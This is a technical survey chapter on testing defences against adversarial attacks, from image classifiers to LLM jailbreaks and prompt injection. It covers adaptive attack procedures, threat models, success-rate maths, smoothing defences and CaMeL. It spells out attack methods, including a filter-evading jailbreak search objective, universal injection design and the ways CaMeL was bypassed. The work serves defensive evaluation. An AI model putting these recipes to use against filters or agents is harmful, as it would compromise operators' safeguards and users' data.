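### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020 most developers had accepted that they should test their defences against adaptive attacks. The share of defence papers with such tests had risen from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and substantially weakened all of them. They write that almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, though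 their case studies describe three that had not.

The table shows some of the results. The permitted amount of change differs between defences, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deliberately different models | 48% | 0% | The attacks stopped too early |
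| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The attacks relied on gradients that the defence makes useless |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | The tester averaged the results of failed attacks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | The attack pursued the wrong objective |

Most of the ensemble's claimed robustness had come from its developers stopping their attack early. The team started with the developers' own attack and code. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of ten cut it to 10%, and three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, succeeded on the remaining pictures.

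Mixup Inference blends a picture with others at random and averages the classifier's predictions. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was 43.9% with this defence and 42.5% without it, so the defence added almost nothing. The defence's developers had found that, on an adversarially trained model, their adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues treat that as a sign that the attack was badly adapted.

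The team initially expected the last defence in the table to resist their attacks. In this defence, a classifier chooses a label, and a detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. The developers' attack tried to raise the score of any wrong label's detector, although only the chosen label's detector could reject the picture. The new attack targeted one wrong label at a time and fooled the classifier and that label's detector together.

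The team chose its thirteen examples to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so breaking all of them doesn't show that every defence of the period was weak. But the team chose them before running the attacks and reported every result. It also contacted the developers of all thirteen. One group never replied, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

### How to adapt an attack

These studies followed much the same procedure, which also applies to language models. Take a chatbot behind a filter as the example.

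1. Specify the defence completely, including the filter's threshold and anything the developer means to keep secret. Code and a working model help a great deal. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.
2. Find what the defence relies on. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might fail. One image defence combined three networks and four scores, but only one of the scores made much difference, so the attack could concentrate on it.
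3. Build an objective that includes the defence. A prompt that would jailbreak the chatbot is useless if the filter blocks it, so the search has to reward both a harmful reply and a passing score.
4. Give the search feedback from the whole defended system, with every component running.
5. Confirm that the attack works with the defence off. If it fails there too, the attack itself may be broken. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first and checking that the attack then succeeds.
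6. Repeat the process after every change to the defence. An attack built for last month's filter is a transferred attack on this month's.

The objective in step 3 might look like this:

score = harmfulness of the reply − λ × max(0, filter score − threshold)

The penalty is zero once the prompt passes the filter, so the search doesn't keep making the prompt look more innocent. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this form against one of the ten detectors. The weight λ must be large enough that the prompts the search finds pass the filter, but small enough that they are still harmful.

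Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's objective consistent if a higher score always means a stronger attack. They also prefer simple objectives. The developers of one defence had tested it with an attack whose objective summed four terms, and Tramèr's team suspected that one term outweighed the others.

The static tests of PAIR left out step 4. The developers of one of the thirteen image defences left it out too. Their defence compressed each picture and restored it before classification. To test it, they built adversarial examples against the plain classifier and then passed them through the compression. They claimed over 75% accuracy even when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues put the compression inside the search and otherwise used an existing attack unchanged. The attack then needed to change 14.8 pixels in a typical picture, about the same as the 15 needed with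 no defence.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same loop, even though the attacks look very different. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates the prompt or the method before the next round.

| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Use gradients to suggest changes of token | Measure how likely the model is to give the wanted reply | Keep the best changes | Edit the prompt |
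| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a prompt | Turn the system's response into a reward | Favour prompts with high rewards | Adjust the attacker model's parameters |
| Search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | A second model gives a number and written comments | Keep the strongest candidates | Add them to the pool for the next round |
| Human | A person writes or edits a prompt | The person watches how the system responds | The person picks promising attempts | The person changes approach |

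Gradient attacks were the standard tool for images but are much less reliable for text. An attack can brighten a pixel very slightly, but it has to replace a word with another word, which can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Gradient attacks are also slow. Nasr and colleagues count 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) for one such attack, GCG, to find a 20-token suffix. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

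In the researchers' reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the response and score after each. It runs 32 sessions for each case, and training makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Their search attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of good candidates and makes altered copies of them. For the human attack, they held an online competition in which people could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls before trying again.

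PAIR follows the loop too, so it becomes an adaptive attack if its scores come from the defended system.

### Whether a program can do the adapting

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and for each attack a person had to work out what the defence relied on and write a suitable objective. Using a standard attack program would repeat the mistake they had found in many papers, where developers ran an adaptive attack designed for an older defence on a new one without changing it.

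Nasr and colleagues are more optimistic about general methods. Their reinforcement learning and search attacks got past many language-model defences using the same basic loop. Yet the researchers call automated evaluation effective but not sufficient, partly because, on a subset of their tests, search succeeded 69% of the time while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. They also warn against treating any particular automated attack as the target for defences, since developers could then tune a defence to stop that attack and little else.

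The two positions differ less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues still chose the method they expected to work best against each defence, and their reinforcement-learning attack needed a different scoring function for each one. People therefore did some of the adapting before the program searched for successful attacks. Attacks on image models had divided the work similarly, with a person writing the attack code and gradient descent running the search.

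The main change since 2020 is in how candidate attacks are proposed. A language model can use a written description of a defence to propose them, which gradient descent can't do. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search the details of MELON, it produced an injection that told the model to behave differently during the second run. The search automated part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only a person could do, though one example doesn't show that a program can do it for every defence.

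For a tester, the disagreement matters mainly when an automated attack fails, because a person still has to ask whether the program searched in the right place. If the attack breaks the defence, it makes no difference that a program found the weakness.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. The detector ran the network 30 times on each picture and flagged it if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner built an adaptive attack that combined the classifier and the detector in one objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures the attack produced.

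They then found that the attack had failed because the detector's uncertainty score varied so widely in size that gradient descent could not balance it against the other parts of the objective. They replaced the objective with one that pushed many fixed versions of the network towards the same wrong label, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. Dropout was still the best of the ten defences, since the attack needed larger changes to the pictures. But a tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the protection it gave.

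A failed attack is better evidence that a defence is strong if the attack would have broken most weak defences. Suppose that 90 of every 100 new defences are weak, and that a tester's attack breaks half of the weak ones and none of the strong ones. Then 45 weak defences and 10 strong ones survive, so a surviving defence has an 18% chance of being strong. If the attack broke 95% of the weak ones, the chance would be 69%. Testers rarely know what share of weak defences their attack would break, and the tester is often the defence's developer, who has a reason to stop when the attack fails.

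Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can reveal a faulty attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate, and an attack with no limit on changes should always succeed.
- An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less.
- An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence.

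Most of these checks carry over to language models, with the query budget replacing the number of steps. In the Gemini tests, for example, the attack that used output scores would have failed the check on access. A failed attack is probably even weaker evidence that a defence works for text than for images, since automated attacks on text are less reliable.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences they knew of did not. Careful testing can still make an attack's failure more informative. Tramèr and colleagues never reduced the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to zero, but they doubted that anyone could do much better. The defence and their attack were both simple, the defence showed no sign of spoiling the gradient, and doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy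 by only one more percentage point. They present this as a reason for confidence rather than proof, because someone may yet think of an attack they did not try.

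## The case for limiting the attacker to realistic means

Tramèr and colleagues worked from published papers and code, and could run the defences they attacked as often as they liked. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page usually doesn't know which agent will read it, what its user asked for or whether there is a filter. A defence that the researchers could break might still stop this person, or take so much effort to break that they give up.

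On this view, a defence is valuable if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or harder to reuse, even if unlimited effort would break it. Shi and colleagues point out that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Most defences therefore make attacks harder but still possible in theory.

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker 10 cents, a success is worth $20, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average. At p = 2%, that is 50 attempts at a total cost of $5, so the attack is profitable. If a defence lowers p to 0.2%, the average cost rises to $50 and the attack loses money. The same defence would not deter someone seeking a secret worth $1,000.

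### What real attackers do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most defences of image classifiers addressed "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Researchers typically assumed that the attacker could make only slight changes to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues asked them to name a plausible attacker and to state that person's goal, knowledge and options, as well as who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train against them.

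A realistic attacker is not always a weaker one. One example is a pirate who streams a boxing match and wants to evade a program that looks for copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result. A defence against tiny changes to pixels would be of little use here, even if it did well in the standard tests.

Another argument for realistic limits comes from network security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack. They summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to programs that flag suspicious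 network traffic, whose gradients outsiders can't see. The most practical attacks on these programs are simple changes made without feedback. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in this field take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

This may only show that simple attacks still work. If a defence stopped them, attackers would have more reason to try something harder, and they might not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best, which is much like a gradient-based search.

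For language models, the lack of gradients is even less of an obstacle. The most successful attack on Gemini 2.5 used only the model's text output, and PAIR cost about three cents per request.

### Limits a test can set

A tester who wants a realistic attacker has to turn the idea into specific restrictions:

- Access can be even more limited than seeing only the model's replies. An attacker who plants an injection in someone else's inbox may not see those either.
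- Knowledge covers the defence and also the situation the attack will meet, such as the user's request and the agent's tools.
- The number of attempts can be one, or as many as the attacker can make before the operator notices.
- Computing cost limits how long the attacker can search for a prompt, including any practice on other models.
- The test can require one attack to work for many users, or let the attacker write a new one for each.

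Published tests often give the attacker more than a real one would have. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out details such as the ID of a target email.

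Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong because, although the participants had unusually good information, a more skilled attacker with the same information might have succeeded more often. The success rates per attempt, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also include beginners' failed attempts.

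### One attack for many users

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit the attacker's knowledge in a way that makes a successful attack more dangerous. They concentrate on universal attacks, which work in many different conversations. They consider these the most worrying because someone can build one with few resources and use it on many people at once.

In their threat model, the attacker doesn't know what private data the agent will hold or what the user has said to it before. The best injection x is the one with the highest average success over all the data and conversations it might meet:

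maximise over x: average of success(x, private data, conversation)

The attacker doesn't know the real data, so they can't compute this average. Instead, they invent N sets of private data and conversations, search for the injection that succeeds on the largest share of them, and hope that it also works on real ones. Shi and colleagues test the injection on examples that the search didn't use. An injection that always works in one conversation but never in others would score badly on this test, while one that works 30% of the time in every conversation would score 30%.

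When an attacker can reuse one prompt against many targets, even a low success rate can compromise many users. For example, if an injection on a popular web page reaches a million agents and succeeds against 0.2% of them, it compromises 2,000 users.

A defence can also make an attack harder to reuse, even if it doesn't stop the original attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 sequences of prompts that had already beaten one of three models, running each sequence three times against each model. The sequences succeeded in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. The success rate against other models varied widely depending on the pair. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, but sequences that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

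Testing only universal attacks would miss an attacker who has a single valuable target, such as the AI assistant used by a company's finance director. That attacker can take the time to study the director and write an injection that would fail against anyone else's assistant.

### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

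1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a prompt injection succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. With p = 0.002 and k = 15, the formula gives

1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 3.0%

The reported rate is a third lower than the formula predicts. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The formula also overestimates the rates for the other models below. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

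| Model | Reported, 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The Opus 5 benchmark has 28 scenarios. Suppose attempts succeed 5.6% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time in the weak scenario, which gives an average of 2.1% across all 28. That is close to the reported 2.0%, though other patterns would also fit.

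Anthropic's test of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface, shows this kind of concentration. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With step-by-step reasoning on and no added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have broken about nine of them. The success rate in the one it broke was about 7.5%, so an operator whose product resembled that scenario would underestimate the risk by relying on the average.

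Learning, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sees why one prompt failed can write a better one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt.

### What the Claude Opus 5 figures measure

The benchmark behind Anthropic's headline result replays previously collected attacks, so the 15 attempts did not involve learning of this kind. Gray Swan and its partners asked people to find injections against leading models in the 28 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that the final set has 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. The benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026, before Opus 5 came out in July.

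The 2.0% therefore measures how often transferred attacks from a fixed set succeed. It is good evidence that strong existing injections rarely work on Opus 5, even without added safeguards. It doesn't show how often someone would succeed with 15 attempts designed for Opus 5. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Anthropic ran a coding test with an adaptive attacker it had optimised on older models. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 of 40 when safeguards inspected incoming data. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and are more likely to get caught the more often they try.

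The browser test allowed only 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 had reasoning on and no added safeguards. They succeeded in none with the company's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming data and outgoing actions. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero out of 129 is impressive, but it would not be surprising even if the same attacks could break 2% of all similar scenarios. It is also weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts.

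### Attackers who learn between attempts

Jain and colleagues measured how much extra attempts help an attacker that can learn. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose input contains a previous user's password.

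A second language model plays the attacker. It writes a prompt, receives the defender's reply and the scorer's feedback, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts afresh each time. Each of three models served as both attacker and defender. There were 945 battles in all, five for every combination of attacker, defender and scenario. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

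| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no weaknesses in any of the three models. The overall success rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the team set to save computing costs. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus up to round 10 and slightly worse at round 15, though the final difference could easily be due to chance.

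The exact rates also depend on the judge. A broader check for leaked information raised the number of successful battles from 108 to 152. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, instead of 7.9% to 16.8%.

More attempts would raise the success rate even for an attacker who learned nothing. To separate this effect from the effect of learning, the team gave some attackers 15 attempts but hid their earlier prompts and the defender's replies. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who saw the full history won 13 of 36. The experiment covered only three scenarios, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have come from feedback.

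Attackers also differed in how well they used their attempts. In the main test, with the same number of rounds, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. A claim that a system is "secure for 15 attempts" therefore means little unless the tester names the attacker.

An operator can make it harder for an attacker to learn by letting the defender remember earlier rounds. When the defender did, an attacker with unchanged instructions won 31% of battles instead of 57%. This protects a system only if the attacker can't avoid that memory by opening a new session, so the operator would need to link sessions to a person or account.

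Defences that take little effort can also help. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, attackers won 26% of battles with the paragraph and 41% without it. It stopped all the observed attacks that relied on fake authority in two scenarios, including the paper-review one, but made no difference to the leaked password. Advocates of limiting the attacker would count this as progress, even though an attacker with more rounds might get around the paragraph.

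### The objection from computing power

Nasr and colleagues accept the computation needed to break a defence as a measure of security only if it is more than anyone can manage, as in cryptography. By that standard, a day on a cluster of graphics processors is far too little.

The price of such an attack supports their view, at least for universal attacks. If a processor costs $3 an hour, running 64 for a day costs about $4,600. That might deter someone who wants to read one stranger's email. But if the resulting injection works on a million users, the search costs less than half a cent per user. A high search cost protects people much better when the attacker has to pay it again for each victim.

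Nasr and colleagues concede that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks. Detectors can also stop people who copy attacks from the internet. In CASCADE, for example, Prompt Guard 2 blocked a published jailbreak text. This has practical value even if a skilled attacker can get past the detectors.

Still, a developer can't show that a defence makes attacks need more resources by testing it with an attack that uses few. A better test would run a strong attack with and without the defence and compare how many queries, or how much money, it needs to reach the same success rate. Nasr and colleagues also think it would be interesting to study how efficiently attackers could achieve results like theirs.

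### Choosing a standard for a deployment

A fixed set of attacks works for routine checks for regressions and known jailbreaks, but it isn't enough to decide whether an agent should have access to a bank account.

For a shopping or email assistant with millions of users, a limited attacker is often the most useful one to test. The operator can restrict the number of attempts, close accounts and undo some of the damage. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats this as a question of costs and benefits, which depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. A simple version of the calculation is

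monthly benefit = attempts per month × drop in success rate × loss per success

If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month and each success costs the operator $20, a defence that cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.2% saves $3,600 a month. That doesn't justify the defence if its false alarms cost $5,000 a month in lost business, but the $360,000 it would save at $2,000 per success does. The operator should measure the drop in success rate using attacks that can spread to many users, and repeat the measurement as attackers adapt.

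The stricter standard of Nasr and colleagues suits systems where one success can cause severe or irreversible harm, since a well-funded attacker may keep trying until something works. It also suits systems that attackers can practise on in private. An operator can limit attempts on its own servers, but if the model and its filter can be downloaded, an attacker can run thousands of trials on their own hardware and send the operator only the prompt that worked.

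## The case for guarantees in place of attack tests

Attack tests give only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. Some researchers therefore think a strong claim about a defence needs an upper bound, which also covers attacks nobody has tried.

One way to get an upper bound on attack success is to prove that prompts of a certain kind rarely succeed. Another is to design the system so that the attacker's text cannot influence certain decisions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that warnings in the prompt and training against attacks provide no such guarantee.

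### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. SmoothLLM applies the same idea to prompts.

Its guarantee covers attack suffixes that Robey and colleagues call "k-unstable", which stop working exactly when k or more of their characters change. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the defender makes N copies and a tie counts as a refusal, then

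P(defence blocks the prompt) = Σ from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With three copies, the defence blocks the prompt if at least two copies fail. If α is 90%, all three fail with probability 72.9% and exactly two fail with probability 24.3%, for a total of 97.2%. The vote therefore cuts the attack's chance of success from 10% to 2.8%, and five copies would cut it to 0.9%. But if α is only 40%, five copies raise the attack's chance of success from 60% to 68%.

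The assumption about k lets the defender calculate α. In one set of GCG prompts that Robey and colleagues used, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, α is about 78% and a vote of ten copies blocks the prompt about 99% of the time. If k is 12, α is about 9% and the same vote blocks it about 0.1% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate estimate of k, which is a property of the attack.

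A small k is plausible for GCG's fragile strings but not for fluent English, which people can still read despite many typos. PAIR's fluent prompts often got past SmoothLLM even in static tests.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they optimised prompts against a smooth approximation of it and then tested them on SmoothLLM itself. These prompts did no better than ordinary GCG prompts, but the attack still searched for suffixes of the kind the guarantee already covers.

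### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The defence changes random characters and words in each copy of the question, then cleans up the copy by, for example, paraphrasing or translating it. The model answers the cleaned copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote favours answering, the model answers the original question.

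They derive a bound that applies to any defence of this type. To block a prompt with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N )

For ten copies and a 99% chance of blocking the prompt, the formula requires α to be at least 98%. The exact calculation above shows that about 78% is enough, so the bound is valid but very cautious, although Lin, Niu and colleagues call it tight. With two copies, which they test to reduce computation, the bound guarantees at most a 63% chance of blocking, even if every altered copy always fails.

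A larger problem is that the theorem starts from α, which still depends on the attack. To connect α to the amount of disruption, Lin, Niu and colleagues assume that α rises by at least L for each unit of disruption, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum on how fast a function can change, not a minimum, so an attack could survive heavy disruption without contradicting the theorem.

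The table shows attack success rates before and after adding the best version of the defence. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, fixed | 95.2% → 0% | 49.4% → 0% | 19.4% → 1% | – |
| PAIR, fixed | 98% → 20% | 12% → 2% | 32% → 10% | 56% → 12% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, fixed | 80% → 38% | 31% → 1% | 60% → 38% | 64% → 31% |
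| PAIR, run against the defended model | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% |

The 38% for AutoDAN-Turbo on Vicuna doesn't contradict the theorem, because those prompts presumably didn't meet its condition on α. But someone who read only the word "guaranteed" in the title would probably not expect that result.

Lin, Niu and colleagues adapted only PAIR to their defence, and it gained at most four points. They left out an adaptive GCG because their defence has no gradient, although Robey and colleagues had already worked around the same problem. They also report no adapted version of AutoDAN-Turbo, the most successful unadapted attack.

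The repair step makes smoothing more usable. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 38.1% with no defence, 36.7% with smoothing and repair, and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. Running ten copies took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7.

### An audit of the assumptions

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether defences of this kind cover what they call semantic jailbreaks. These are fluent prompts, such as role-play scenarios, whose harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole text. Rewording them preserves that meaning, and they contain no gibberish to delete.

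The audit covered six defences that screen or alter the input. For each defence, the team wrote down the assumption it depends on and predicted how the results would look if that assumption failed. They then ran 100 jailbreak prompts, drawn from more than 40 public sources, on six open models. The prompts were fixed, and the attacker didn't know which defence was running.

Four models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table gives success rates for the five defences tested on single prompts.

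| Defence | Assumption about the attack | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | A few character changes break it | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | It is a block of text at the end of the prompt | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and refilling the gaps removes it | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
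| Perplexity filter | It is improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

No defence lowered the mean by more than 2.7 points. The Erase-and-Check result matches the team's prediction especially well. If an attack sits at the end of a prompt, deleting more of the ending should eventually expose the plain harmful request, but the attack success rate stayed at 13.16% whether the defence could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

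Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, mainly because SmoothLLM raised the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The evidence for this is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the team made 30 such comparisons without correcting for the number. The perplexity filter can only block prompts, yet Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% under it, so some of the differences must be noise.

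The sixth defence monitors whole conversations for signs that harmful requests are building up. Against attacks spread over four turns, 42.1% of conversations ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12% of those. It also flagged 15% of the other conversations. The team compares the 42.1% with the 13.3% for single prompts, but these were different attacks. Without an undefended rate for the four-turn attacks, the comparison doesn't show how much the monitor helped.

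The audit also asks whether a defender could certify a vote in practice. Nobody knows α for a new prompt, so the defender has to estimate it from the votes. If all N copies agree, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate of agreement above

0.025^(1/N)

When all copies agree, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the majority's true share is 48% with five copies and 54% with six, so a defender needs at least six to show that the true share is above half. Semantic Smoothing used seven, which gives 59% if they all agree but 42% if one differs. Certification was therefore possible in principle, but 192 of 1,200 conversations still ended in a jailbreak.

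Even a unanimous vote shows only that the system would probably reach the same verdict again. A jailbreak that survives every rewording also gets a unanimous vote.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

A defence against prompt injection can avoid assumptions about the attacker's wording by limiting what that wording can affect. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does this with two language models, one to plan and one to read. The design builds on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison.

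*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the process using the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls the second model, which can read the messages but has no tools.
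3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies written by the operator, and allows or blocks the call.

An attacker might inject an instruction into the channel telling the agent to forward the user's inbox. The planning model never receives this instruction, and the reading model can't act on it. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the attack fails however persuasive the text is. This restriction is stronger than the tool filter in AgentDojo, which limited which tools the agent could use but not how it used them.

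Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use "control-flow integrity" to mean that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal model of the labels, in which changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

### What CaMeL leaves open

The injection can still change the data that the plan uses. It might cause the reading model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would then send the message to the attacker. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted text would stop this, but it would also block the user's request, because Bob's real address also comes from untrusted text.

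An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step to close any cookie notice, so the team put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

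CaMeL checks policies at each tool call, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as that the agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check such rules before the program runs. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so its guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks.

The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked one agent to get information about job applicants from a second agent and have a third send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first agent included the summary, which contained the injection, in its instructions to the third. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

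The team fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. They warn against treating a 0% rate on this benchmark as evidence of general robustness. Attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded even without CaMeL, which may only be because the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

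### The cost in completed tasks

The planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so an unexpected format can make the program fail. The model also can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks that a lead agent shares among four others. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The fix for communication between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. They ran CaMeL without security policies, which would probably block some legitimate tasks too.

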